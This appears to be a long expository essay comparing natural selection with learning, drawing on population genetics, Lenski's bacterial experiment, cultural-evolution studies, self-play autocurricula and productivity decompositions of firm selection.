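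Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithms, games, and evolution*, extended the match to sexual populations, in which mating keeps reshuffling the genes. They treated each gene as a player in a game, its variants as the player's options, and the organism's fitness as a payoff that all the players share. When fitness differences are small, the standard equations of population genetics are the same as those for players who all use multiplicative weights. This method balances past payoffs against keeping the weights spread over many options, and the researchers suggested that this offers a new way to look at how sexual populations keep their diversity.

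A shared equation lets people carry results from one field to the other, as with the 23 generations and the 23 heads. It also bears on the numbers claim, since one person with a pencil can reproduce the changing shares of a whole field of plants. But it doesn't show that the same process occurs in both. A weight on a spring and a current in a simple electrical circuit can follow the same equation, even though the physical processes are different. Buckley and colleagues accept that Bayes' rule is equivalent to the mathematics of selection, but they treat selection and learning as different mechanisms.

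The same equation can also describe selection as climbing a gradient. In the field of plants, the average number of offspring is 1 + sp, where p is the deep-rooted share, so the slope with respect to p is s. The share equation multiplies that slope by p(1 − p) and divides by the average to get the change in p. The population therefore moves uphill each generation, although no plant's roots change. A step of this form can come from many plants reproducing at different rates or from one calculation of a slope, so we can't use the equation to decide whether gradient descent is selection.

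It also leaves out where new types come from. If you are certain that a coin is fair, no run of heads will change your mind, just as deep roots can't spread through a field where no plant has them. Bayes' rule needs a complete list of hypotheses at the start. For the lock with 23 wheels, that list would have 26²³ entries, too many for any computer to store. A population doesn't need the list, because it only has to maintain the types that currently exist, and mutation supplies new ones.

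### The argument from origins

People who accept that brains and neural networks can learn without selection may still argue that this ability originates in selection, because brains evolved by natural selection and people used their brains to design gradient descent.

This is convincing as history, but it is an incomplete explanation of what a brain or a neural network learns. A rat's ancestors never saw the maze it is running, so natural selection can explain why rats can learn mazes but not why this one turns left at the third junction. Having many ancestors also does not mean that the rat needs other rats in order to learn.

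Natural induction might also escape the fallback argument, because nobody has to select springs for their tendency to creep. All real springs creep to some extent, and shocks are common. Buckley and colleagues conclude that natural selection isn't the only possible source of spontaneous adaptation. If they are right, Dawkins's argument by elimination fails because it leaves out a candidate.

The simulations' results warrant caution. The masses had to settle much faster than the shocks arrived, and the springs had to creep much more slowly than the shocks arrived. The researchers chose these timings, but a non-living network in nature would have to meet them by accident. Most of the natural networks they suggest, such as proteins, ecosystems and societies, consist of living things or their products, so selection has already acted there. The main exception is the chemistry that preceded life,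 and they call their ideas about it speculation. They reply that the conditions for natural selection are also rare in the physical world, and that nobody knows how those conditions first arose.

Bickhard and Campbell would probably ask why the network suits the problem. When a network reduces its own strain, it suits the problem because the springs that learn also define the problem. When the problem comes from outside, someone or something has to give the network a suitable structure, and in the simulations the researchers did. Buckley and colleagues answer that selection also depends on a regularity it didn't create. If similar organisms didn't tend to have similar fitness, past success wouldn't indicate where improvements lie, and selection would do no better than guessing. It is therefore unfair to require an explanation for this kind of fit only from natural induction.

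A bigger reservation is how little complexity the creeping springs added. Arthur measures complexity by how long a blind search would take. By the bell-curve estimate, the median run in the first scenario found an arrangement that an ordinary restart would find about once in 3,000 tries. That is equivalent to finding between two and three letters of the lock's 23-letter phrase. The final arrangement as a whole is much more complex than that, because each restart includes a round of settling, which achieves far more than a blind guess. But a ball can settle too, and the creeping springs added only the equivalent of those two or three letters.

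## What larger numbers and interaction add to adaptation

A baker with a notebook can adapt alone, and a spam filter in training can too, by the broad definition. Many interacting agents might still adapt faster or find things that one agent never would, and their numbers and interaction could each help in different ways.

### How often a useful mutation succeeds

If each newborn has a probability U of carrying a new useful mutation, a population of N produces about NU such mutations per generation. Chance eliminates most of them while they are still rare. For example, if a mutation raises a plant's average number of surviving offspring from 1 to 1.02, the first plant to have it still has a 36 per cent chance of leaving none, under the usual assumptions about luck in reproduction. Any offspring it does leave run the same risk, and the mutation eventually spreads to the whole population only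 about 4 per cent of the time.

A mutation with a small advantage s has a chance of about 2s of taking over a large population, a result that Krug (2018), in *Population Genetics and Evolution*, credits to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. (A slightly different model of reproduction gives s instead of 2s.) About 2NUs successful mutations therefore arise per generation, provided they are rare enough not to interfere with each other. Each then needs about 2 ln N / s generations to spread. The table uses U = 10⁻⁷ and s = 0.02.

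| | N = 10,000 | N = 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| New useful mutations per generation | 0.001 | 1 |
| Generations between successful ones | 25,000 | 25 |
| Generations for one to take over | about 920 | about 1,600 |

Making a search a thousand times faster helps little if it guesses blindly, but it helps a great deal if the search keeps its earlier successes and can feasibly find each step.

Numbers also protect small advantages from drift. In Haldane's model, the chance that one new mutation takes over a population of any size is approximately

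(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

In a population of 100, a mutation with an advantage of 0.1 per cent has a 1.1 per cent chance of taking over. The chance is 1 per cent for a mutation with no effect and 0.9 per cent for one with a disadvantage of 0.1 per cent, so selection barely distinguishes the three. In a population of 10,000, the useful mutation is 20 times as likely to take over as the neutral one, and the harmful one practically never does. As a rule, selection outweighs drift only if the advantage is well above 1/N, where N is the population size.

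A very small population can become steadily less fit because harmful mutations are more common than useful ones. Izutsu, Lake and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution*, describe experiments in which researchers repeatedly restart a population from a single cell. Selection can then remove only lethal mutations, and fitness falls even in a constant environment.

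### When useful mutations compete

In the population of 10 million, about 64 successful mutations would start to spread in the time one of them needs to take over. Bacteria mostly reproduce by copying themselves, so two useful mutations that arise in different cells usually can't end up in the same descendant. Instead, the two lineages compete, which biologists call clonal interference, and the one with the smaller advantage usually dies out. Sexual species have less of this problem because mating can bring the mutations together.

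Competition among beneficial mutations reduces the benefit of a larger population. According to *The Speed of Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations*, adaptation speeds up less and less as a population grows, although the mutations that win are more beneficial. Useful mutations can also become rarer after initially spreading. In three evolution experiments described in *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks*, 63 per cent of the mutations identified became rarer after reaching a peak, and more than half of those had died out by the end.

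Izutsu and colleagues tested how discarding most of a large population affects its adaptation. They kept 48 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* for 150 days. Each day, every population grew to about 500 million cells, and the researchers moved a half, an eighth, a hundredth or a thousandth of it to fresh food. Moving a smaller fraction loses more useful mutations, but the survivors go through more generations before the food runs out. The populations cut to a hundredth or a thousandth adapted more than the others. An earlier theory, which assumed that useful mutations are rare, had predicted the fastest adaptation when about an eighth survive. The result matches the researchers' simulations of populations where useful mutations are common and compete.

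The result means that, at this scale, time for selection to work was scarcer than variation. Even the harshest cut left about 500,000 cells, and those bacteria went through about ten generations a day, compared with three for the populations cut to an eighth. The result doesn't mean that small populations adapt better.

Large populations may even do worse in the long run if there are many separate fitness peaks. In the simulations in *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes* (Handel and Rozen, 2009), large populations gained fitness faster but often got stuck on a nearby peak, while smaller ones sometimes drifted away and reached a higher one. Because drift is random, it doesn't reliably lead to a higher peak.

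### Twelve flasks since 1988

The best-known evidence on adaptation in large populations comes from an experiment that the American biologist Richard Lenski started in 1988 with 12 flasks of nearly identical *E. coli*. Mauger (2025) describes the routine in *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU*. Every day, someone moves 1 per cent of each population into a fresh flask, where the bacteria grow for six to seven generations until they have used up the glucose. The team freezes samples every 500 generations so that it can later thaw an ancestor and let it compete with its descendants in the same flask. Fitness in this experiment is the ratio of the two competitors' growth rates.

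After 50,000 generations, a typical population was about 70 per cent fitter than the ancestor, as Lenski reports in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017). Most of the gain came early, which raises the question of whether fitness was approaching a limit. Two curves fitted the first 50,000 generations fairly well. With t as the number of generations and w as fitness relative to the ancestor, they are

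w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)

w = (1 + 0.00515t)^0.095

The first curve levels off at a fitness of 1.70, while the second keeps rising, but ever more slowly. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, compared the two by running more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the first curve predicted a gain of 1.3 per cent and the second 3.9 per cent. The actual gain was 5.1 per cent. This is strong evidence against a limit of 1.70, though no finite experiment can prove that fitness has no limit. On the second curve, the bacteria would become twice as fit as the ancestor after about 286,000 generations, or nearly 120 years of daily transfers.

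One reason for the slowdown is that useful mutations became scarcer. *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution* (2024) reports tests of insertions in every gene. The share of harmful mutations changed little over 50,000 generations, but the share of useful ones fell sharply.

A larger supply of mutations helped only a little. Three of the nine populations had evolved mutation rates about 100 times the original, and these were the three fittest in every test. But a typical pair of populations differed in fitness by only a few per cent.

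The experiment's most famous result is also hard to explain by numbers alone. The flasks contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved to eat it, but none of the other 11 had done so by 66,000 generations. Lenski points out that every population had tried billions of mutations, so they didn't lack variation. The new ability required an unusual rearrangement of DNA, which switched on the gene for a transporter protein. The bacteria also needed other mutations before they could grow efficiently on citrate, so, as with the combination lock, many tries did not make up for missing steps.

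Barrick (2025), in *LTEE Updates*, reports that the experiment returned to Michigan State University in September 2025, at 82,000 generations, after a few years in Texas. On the same site, Alexa Morton, who was managing the Texas laboratory at the time, describes how one population changed colour on its test plates. At 80,000 generations, about one colony in a hundred was red and the rest were white. By 80,767, all 54 colonies were red. The colour mutation doesn't affect fitness in the flasks, so Morton concludes that it spread because it was in the same genome as a useful mutation. If so, useful mutations were still sweeping through a population after 36 years in the same conditions.

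All 12 populations are about the same size, so the experiment doesn't show how a much smaller one would have done.

### Group size and human skills

People can lose useful skills when few of them are available to pass the skills on. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model of this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), to explain why the people of Tasmania seem to have given up several technologies after rising seas cut them off from Australia. In the model, N learners all copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, typically by an amount α, but their results vary, and a few surpass the person they copied. If β measures how much the results vary, average skill changes in each generation by

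−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

If α is seven times β, skill improves only in populations of more than about 616 people. In smaller populations, too few learners get lucky, and the skill decays. Each doubling of the population adds 0.69β, so the benefit again grows logarithmically with population size.

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) tested the idea in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*. Groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people played a computer game in which they could make a simple arrowhead or a complicated fishing net and learn from each other's work. In larger groups, players' knowledge deteriorated less, they improved existing designs more often, and they were more likely to retain both skills. Because the researchers set the group sizes, the result is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of existing societies. But playing a game for one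 session is very different from passing on a skill for centuries.

Nicolas Fay and colleagues (2019) got a different result in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, an experiment in which 543 people made paper planes. Each learner could study planes by one, two or four people from the previous round. Those who saw more planes had access to better ones, but flight distances improved over the rounds only when learners saw one person's work. People who practised without seeing anyone else's planes improved by a similar amount. The researchers suspected that learners struggled to remember and compare several examples at once. Henrich's formula relies on learners being able to identify the best person to copy.

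Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) criticized the models more broadly in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argued that the models work only under implausible conditions, such as everyone learning from the most skilled person. In many small societies, children learn mainly from their parents. If all learners in Henrich's model did this, the ln N term would disappear and population size would not affect average skill. They also argued that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence conflicts with the models' predictions. Among hunter-gatherers, for instance, larger populations don't reliably have more complicated tools.

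Henrich and several other supporters of the hypothesis replied that population size also has an effect in models with more realistic learning, where people can learn from their parents first and improve later by copying others. They added that a census of one group is a poor measure if its members learn from neighbouring groups. They could cite a 2010 study of ten island societies in Oceania by Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, which found more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones, where populations were larger, but Vaesen and colleagues were not persuaded.

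The reply about neighbours is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because nobody can count how many people a prehistoric toolmaker learned from. The critics have the better case about the archaeological record, but their argument doesn't undermine the narrower finding that, in some conditions, a larger group is less likely to lose a difficult skill.

### Too much contact

*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) reports that partly connected groups outperformed fully connected groups of the same size, even though each player had fewer people to learn from at a time. Players combined ingredients to make virtual medicines, and the best medicines required combining discoveries from different lines of research. In fully connected groups, players quickly copied whoever was doing best, so they all ended up on the same line.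 Groups split into partly separate subgroups kept several lines going, and by later combining them, they produced complex medicines that the fully connected groups never found.

In this result, much as in clonal interference, the current leader displaces a weaker rival that might have become useful later. Total isolation wouldn't have helped either, because the subgroups had to meet to combine what they had found.

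The best amount of separation depends on the problem. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) had groups of 16 people search for the best spot on a hidden landscape. Groups did better when information spread quickly, although the researchers had designed the landscape to favour slow spread. The result may differ from Derex and Boyd's because Mason and Watts's players had to find one high point, whereas Derex and Boyd's had to join separate discoveries.

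Seeing other people's answers can also make a crowd's estimates more alike without making them more accurate. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 people to estimate facts and then let them revise their estimates. Compared with a control group who saw no one else's answers, the estimates of people who saw them moved closer together, but the group's overall error didn't improve. An outsider who saw how closely they agreed might have placed too much confidence in the result.

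### Rivals that change the problem

The interactions discussed so far mostly involve copying or competing over a problem that stays the same. Rivals and parasites can also change the problem. If bacteria become resistant to a virus, the virus needs a new way to infect them, and if it finds one, the bacteria need a new defence.

In *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution*, Steve Paterson and colleagues (2010) grew a virus with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In one treatment, both evolved. In the control, the researchers kept supplying the virus with bacteria that hadn't evolved, so only the virus could change. The virus's genes evolved much faster when the bacteria evolved too, especially the genes involved in infection. Separate populations of coevolving viruses also diverged more from one another.

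Fast change doesn't have to produce complexity, though, since a virus might just replace one simple adaptation with another. Zaman and colleagues studied complexity directly in Avida, a system of self-copying programs. A parasite in Avida that shares a logic function with a host can take 80 per cent of the host's processing time. The researchers scored each host from one to five, by the number of basic operations its hardest function needs, and compared several treatments.

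| Treatment | How complex the hosts became |
|---|---|
| No parasites | Least complex |
| Parasites that coevolve with the hosts | Most complex |
| Coevolving parasites, removed halfway | Well below full coevolution, but above no parasites |
| A fixed mixture of parasites from the midpoint of an earlier run | In between |
| A replay of how the parasites changed in an earlier run | In between |
| One host and one parasite at a time, without populations | No clear difference from no parasites |

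Hosts could have kept switching between two easy functions, with the parasites following them. Zaman and colleagues argue that the parasites' "memory" prevented this. Individual parasites came to perform four or five functions, so when hosts returned to a function they had abandoned, some parasites could still attack them. Hosts could then escape only by performing a function that few parasites had, and such functions were usually harder.

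The last treatment tests whether this memory matters. The researchers found a mutant host that resisted the current parasite, then a mutant parasite that could infect the new host, and so on for 50 rounds. Hosts and parasites kept adapting to each other, but each round began with a single survivor, so no parasites adapted to earlier hosts remained. Complexity stayed low, as it did in populations of up to 14,400 hosts without parasites. In this system, therefore, large numbers and interaction each did little to increase complexity without the other.

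The two treatments with parasites from earlier runs suggest that the parasites also had to respond to the particular hosts they faced. The replay is weaker evidence than it looks, because the hosts wiped out the parasites in 30 runs, compared with 12 under full coevolution. Some of those hosts may have stayed simpler because nothing was attacking them. But hosts eliminated the fixed mixture in only 3 of 49 runs, and they still ended up simpler than hosts under full coevolution.

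Parasites also made the hosts better at changing. Mutations that swapped one function for another in a single step were more than ten times as common in hosts that had coevolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved alone.

Interaction can create opportunities as well as threats. In one of Lenski's flasks, two types of *E. coli* have lived together for over 40,000 generations. One is better at using the glucose that Lenski and his colleagues supply. The other is better at using acetate, which the bacteria release as waste, so the bacteria themselves created this second way to live.

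### Autocurricula

In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that a trainer arranges so that each prepares the learner for the next. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, proposed that interacting learners sometimes produce such a sequence, an "autocurriculum", without a trainer arranging it. They illustrated this with a player who places black stones alone on a Go board and tries to surround the most territory. Once the player discovers that the best solution is to put stones all along the edge, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the task into Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

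The hypothesis is that this happens under certain conditions, and Leibo and colleagues describe how it can fail. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, each side can keep adapting to the other forever without learning anything new. Forgetting causes a similar problem, because a player that can no longer beat an old strategy may have to relearn how. Successful training programs therefore usually make a player face a large and varied set of its own earlier versions, which serves the same purpose as the mixture of parasites in Avida.

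Later in 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known demonstration, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. Two teams of simulated agents, rewarded only for hiding or finding, played hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first. The researchers counted six such stages. Agents rewarded for exploring, without opponents, developed behaviour less like human tool use. However, practice at hide-and-seek gave the agents a modest advantage on only some of the other tasks the researchers tested.

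KataGo, a Go program that learned mostly by playing against itself, became much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo by luring it into blunders rather than by playing well. A 2024 follow-up tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them. Millions of games had prepared KataGo for opponents like its own earlier versions, but not for one that played unlike any of them.

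The evidence since 2019 supports the modest version of the hypothesis, that competition can generate useful problems nobody designed. It gives less support to the stronger claim that these problems will keep getting harder or will cover everything that matters. Self-play also shows that the "many agents" can be one learner and saved earlier versions of itself, which counts against the view that interaction requires a population of separate individuals.

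### Races without net gain

Rivals can also put a lot of effort into cancelling out each other's gains, like the trees that all grow taller and get no more light. Selection can even favour every replacement in a series while fitness relative to the ancestor falls. Lenski describes yeast experiments by Charlotte Paquin and Julian Adams in which type B outcompeted and replaced type A, and type C then did the same to type B, but A would have beaten C.

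Lenski's own bacteria have not had this problem, since they keep getting better at beating the ancestor. But *The stagnation paradox* points out that a strain can win in a shared flask without growing faster when it is alone. When researchers grew the strains separately after 20,000 generations, the evolved populations produced fewer cells from the same amount of sugar than the 1988 ancestor did, partly because the evolved cells were larger.

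## How much selection among firms changes an economy

Firms differ, and some grow while others close, so selection might explain how an economy comes to fit its conditions. Economists more often explain this fit by assuming that firms maximise profit. Armen Alchian thought this assumption made no sense under uncertainty, because a manager choosing between two plans faces overlapping ranges of possible profit. One plan may have a higher average and the other a smaller risk of ruin, and nobody can know beforehand which will earn more. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Alchian proposed that profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, whatever their managers were trying to do.

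In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and they may look far-sighted. If the stations move to another road, the travellers stranded there can set off again, so the pattern of traffic changes even though nobody has changed route.

The same reasoning applies to a rise in wages. Every employer might truthfully report in a survey that it hasn't changed the size of its workforce in response. But firms that already used fewer workers per machine now have a cost advantage, so more of them survive. The industry ends up with fewer workers per machine, as textbook theory predicts.

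To survive, a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, and luck may be enough. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's long record of success is therefore weak evidence of skill unless we know how many firms started out.

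Alchian also gave a reason why many firms might learn things that one firm couldn't. If a firm changes its prices in a year when the economy changes too, it can't tell which change affected its profits. When many firms try different prices in the same year, their results are easier to compare.

### Friedman's "as if" and Winter's objection

Milton Friedman went further in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that economists may treat firms as if they knew their costs and demand and maximised their expected returns, much as an expert billiards player makes shots as if he had worked out the geometry. Firms that fell far short of maximising returns would tend to lose resources and fail.

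Alchian's argument doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Selection can only act on what firms have tried, and Alchian warned economists not to assume that the survivors would be close to the best possible. Even so, according to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation now claim Alchian's paper as support.

In 1964 the economist Sidney Winter published the main objection, that selection acts on what firms do, whereas Friedman's conclusion is about how they would respond if conditions changed. Suppose one café owner always charges three times the cost of the ingredients, and another recalculates the best price every month. As long as the first owner's price happens to be the best one, the two cafés earn the same and selection favours neither. When rents or customers' tastes change, only the second owner adjusts. An economist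 who assumed that both maximise profit would wrongly predict that the first would adjust too, and predicting responses to change is much of the theory's purpose.

Winter also pointed out that selection among firms requires two conditions that Friedman had assumed. Behaviour has to persist, because a firm that picks a new plan at random every year doesn't keep a good one. Profitable firms also have to grow. If the better café's owner takes the profits out of the business instead of expanding it, the café's share of the market stays the same.

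### Routines as the thing retained

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Winter and Richard Nelson addressed the problem of persistence by arguing that firms retain routines, which are regular ways of doing things such as ordering stock, hiring staff or deciding how much to spend on research. They compared routines to genes. Employees remember many routines by carrying them out, and a routine can outlast the people who started it.

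Unlike genes, routines can change because someone wants to improve them. In Nelson and Winter's simulations, a firm that earned less than a target return searched for a better technique, either among those similar to its own or among those its rivals used. A firm that met the target kept its technique, and profitable firms invested and grew. The model roughly reproduced the growth of output, wages and capital per worker in the United States between 1909 and 1949, although no firm in it maximised profit. Standard growth theory fits the same figures, so the match is a reason to take the model seriously but not to prefer it to the standard theory.

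Alchian had already suggested that imitation, innovation and profit are the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and selection in biology. He noted that imitation can also create variation, since a firm that copies a rival badly may accidentally find something better.

### Whether firms copy well enough

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) doubts that the effects of selection among firms can accumulate. He accepts that firms compete, die and occasionally produce new ones, as when employees leave to start a company. But much of a firm's character depends on its senior managers, and a new firm can't copy them. DNA, by contrast, copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters. If each new firm kept half of what distinguished its parent, only about 6 per cent would remain after four generations.

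Yudkowsky also estimates how much information bankruptcy can supply. If half of all firms fail in each round, survival provides at most one bit per round, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ten rounds would provide at most ten bits, enough to find about two letters of the combination lock's 23-letter phrase. He concludes that people design the complicated features of firms and that bankruptcy adds very little.

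One reader commented on the post that firms can copy a successful idea without anything like reproduction. Another replied that they often don't, citing how few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control after W. Edwards Deming and others had promoted it for decades.

An experiment with Indian textile firms gives better evidence. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants, and reported in *Does Management Matter?* (2013) that productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year. About nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firms, but few to other firms in the study. So Yudkowsky is right that firms can be poor at copying each other, though copying within a firm seems to work much better.

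Some firms put great effort into copying their own routines accurately. The chip maker Intel developed a method called "Copy Exactly!", in which a new factory reproduces the equipment and settings of the factory where engineers perfected the process. A restaurant chain does something similar with each new branch. A firm that grows this way copies its routines many times without producing any new firms, so counting generations of firms misses most of the copying. Firms can also pass software and engineering drawings to one another without loss.

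Spin-offs provide some evidence of inheritance too. The economist Steven Klepper found that, in the early American car industry, companies founded by people who had worked at leading carmakers tended to outlast other new companies. The founders may have brought good routines with them. The leading carmakers may also have attracted the most able people, who would have done well anyway.

I think Yudkowsky is right that births and bankruptcies of whole firms couldn't build up complex organisation by themselves. His objection is much weaker against the accumulation of practices, because a practice can outlive the firm that invented it and can spread through a firm that never reproduces. But people design many of these practices with a good idea of what will work, so selection alone doesn't explain their improvement.

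### Firms that don't change

The American sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that firms mostly can't adapt and that new kinds of organisation replace them. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), they listed obstacles to change. A firm has money tied up in plant and staff, its managers see only part of what is happening, and any reorganisation threatens somebody's position. In a 1984 paper, they added that selection favours inertia. Customers and investors prefer organisations that perform reliably, and reliable organisations do the same things every day, which makes them hard to change.

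On this view, a firm that reorganises takes on some of the risks of a new firm. Terry Amburgey and colleagues (1993) tested this in *Resetting the Clock*, using records of 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. Major changes initially made a newspaper more likely to fail, but the added risk declined over time.

Hannan and Freeman claimed that firms usually change more slowly than their surroundings. If they are right, most of an industry's improvement should come from better firms displacing worse ones.

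### Splitting up an industry's growth

Economists can check this by splitting productivity growth into parts. An industry's productivity, P, is the average of its firms' productivities, p, weighted by each firm's share of the industry, s. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, divide the change in P into five terms:

- Within: Σ s₀Δp, the improvement in continuing firms at their original shares.
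- Between: Σ (p₀ − P₀)Δs, the gain when continuing firms that started above average grow, or those that started below it shrink.
- Cross: Σ ΔsΔp, which is positive when the firms that improve are also the ones that grow.
- Entry: Σ s₁(p₁ − P₀), the contribution of new firms.
- Exit: −Σ s₀(p₀ − P₀), which is positive when the firms that close were below average.

The subscripts 0 and 1 mean the start and end of the period. Suppose an industry has three firms at a time. A and B operate throughout, while C closes and D replaces it. Productivity is output per hour, and the shares are shares of hours worked.

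| Firm | Share at start | Productivity at start | Share at end | Productivity at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 120 | 50% | 130 |
| B | 40% | 95 | 30% | 100 |
| C | 20% | 70 | – | – |
| D | – | – | 20% | 110 |

The industry's productivity rises 17 points, from 100 to 117. The within term adds 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 6 points. The between term adds 2.5, because A started above average and grew while B started below average and shrank. The cross term adds 0.5, entry adds 2, and C's exit adds 6.

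The method closely resembles the Price equation, with a firm's growth in share corresponding to fitness. The between and exit terms, which total 8.5 points, correspond to selection, and the within and cross terms, which total 6.5 points, to transmission. In Price's equation the cross term belongs with firms' own improvements, although economists often count it as a benefit of reallocation.

Entry has no counterpart in Price's equation, because every offspring in the equation has a parent. If D's founders had left A, we could count D as A's offspring, and the 17 points would split into 12.5 for selection and 4.5 for transmission. If they had left B, the split would be 7.5 and 9.5. The usual business statistics don't record where founders came from, so we can't use them to determine how much of an industry's growth is selection in Price's sense.

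### American factories and shops

Foster and colleagues applied the method to American manufacturing from 1977 to 1987, using census records of individual plants. They mainly measured multifactor productivity, which compares output with labour, capital and materials combined. This measure rose by 10.2 per cent over the decade. The table also gives results for output per hour and for a second method that weights each plant by its average share over the period and has no separate cross term.

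| Measure and weights | Within | Between | Cross | Net entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor productivity, starting shares | 48% | −8% | 34% | 26% |
| Multifactor productivity, average shares | 65% | 10% | – | 25% |
| Output per hour, starting shares | 77% | 8% | −14% | 29% |
| Output per hour, average shares | 70% | 0% | – | 30% |

Net entry, which combines entry and exit, is similar in every row, but the other terms vary a lot. Data errors may be one reason. If a plant overstates its output in 1987, its productivity and share of output appear to rise, which inflates the cross term. Foster and colleagues think using average shares reduces this problem, although it also mixes some of the effects of changing shares into the within term.

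The figure for net entry probably overstates how much replacing plants raised productivity. If we set the average productivity of continuing plants in 1977 at 1.00, the plants that later closed were at 0.96. By 1987, continuing plants had reached 1.10 and new plants were at 1.09. The new plants were well above the 1977 average but no more productive than the older plants still operating. If the closed plants had stayed open and improved as fast as the continuing ones, they would have reached about 1.06. New plants produced about a fifth of output, so by this estimate replacement added about 0.7 points to productivity, compared with the 2.7 points that the method attributes to net entry. The 0.7 figure may be too low, because plants that were about to close might not have improved as fast as the others.

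Recent Irish evidence supports that caution. *Firm dynamics and productivity by age* (2025) reports that firms' performance declined in the years before they closed, and that new firms caught up with established ones within about five years. The second finding also matters for the American figures. If a plant opens in 1978 and improves for nine years, comparing 1977 with 1987 counts all of its improvement as entry, whereas yearly comparisons would count most of it as growth within the plant. This helps to explain why studies of short periods find a small contribution from entry. In the earlier studies that Foster and colleagues reviewed, the share of multifactor productivity growth that occurred within plants ranged from 23 to 100 per cent.

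Continuing plants accounted for 93 per cent of the growth in the steel industry's output per hour between 1977 and 1987, even though small mills that melt scrap were displacing huge integrated steelworks. This figure weights plants by their starting shares. Many of the continuing plants had cut their workforces drastically and re-equipped.

In American retailing, by contrast, a 2006 study by Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found that almost all the growth in labour productivity in the 1990s came from more productive shops replacing less productive ones. Much of that growth came from new branches of national chains, which displaced independent shops. Hannan and Freeman's account fits the independents well. But the chains were existing firms that grew by copying their own branches, so replacing old shops doesn't always mean replacing old firms with new ones.

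### Selection on profit

Even strong selection need not favour the most efficient firms. Most studies measure a plant's output by its revenue, so a plant that charges high prices looks productive. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (2008), studied American industries with simple products, such as ready-mixed concrete, where they could observe prices and quantities separately. More efficient plants tended to charge lower prices. Survival depended on profitability, and differences in demand affected survival more than differences in physical efficiency did.

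A concrete plant with no competitor nearby may outlast a more efficient one in a crowded city. New plants charged less than established ones, so studies that relied on revenue underestimated the new plants' efficiency. That underestimate partly offsets the reasons to think the usual figures overstate the contribution of entry.

The firms that survive are adapted to making money under the conditions they face. They may do this by making things cheaply, but also by having a good location, loyal customers or a way of keeping rivals out. Selection on profit therefore raises an economy's efficiency only to the extent that efficiency makes firms profitable.

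### Recent evidence from Japan, Europe and America

*Sources of Productivity Growth by Firm Size* (Fukao, Kim and Kwon, 2026) applied the same five-term method to Japanese firms between 2000 and 2019, using a database with about 237,000 firms a year. Changes inside firms drove most of the rises and falls in productivity growth until 2015. Between 2015 and 2019, their contribution turned negative, and shifts between continuing firms became a major source of growth.

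The exit term was negative in every period, which means that the firms that left had been more productive than average, the opposite of what selection would be expected to produce. Among exits with a known cause, mergers accounted for about half of the effect. Firms that left through mergers were about 8 per cent more productive than the average survivor. In the long run, the merged companies produced about 10 per cent more per hour of labour than the separate firms had, although Fukao and colleagues think this was probably because they had more capital per worker. A firm's routines may continue inside the buyer after a merger, so it is misleading to assume that every exit eliminates them.

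These results also depend on which firms the database covers, since a firm counted as new when it first appeared there and as an exit when it disappeared. Cherniwchan and Najjar (2026) show in *Sample Bias in Decompositions of Economic Dynamics* that applying this kind of method to a sample of firms gives biased results, and that correcting the bias meaningfully changes the results in data from India.

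In many rich countries, selection among firms seems to be getting weaker. In *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe*, Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues (2025) found that job reallocation, the rate at which some firms add jobs while others cut them, has fallen since 2000 in all 19 countries they examined. Firms' employment has also become less responsive to changes in their productivity. In the United States, the share of firms that are new each year has fallen from about 14 to 7 per cent, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Why innovation isn't translating into productivity growth*.

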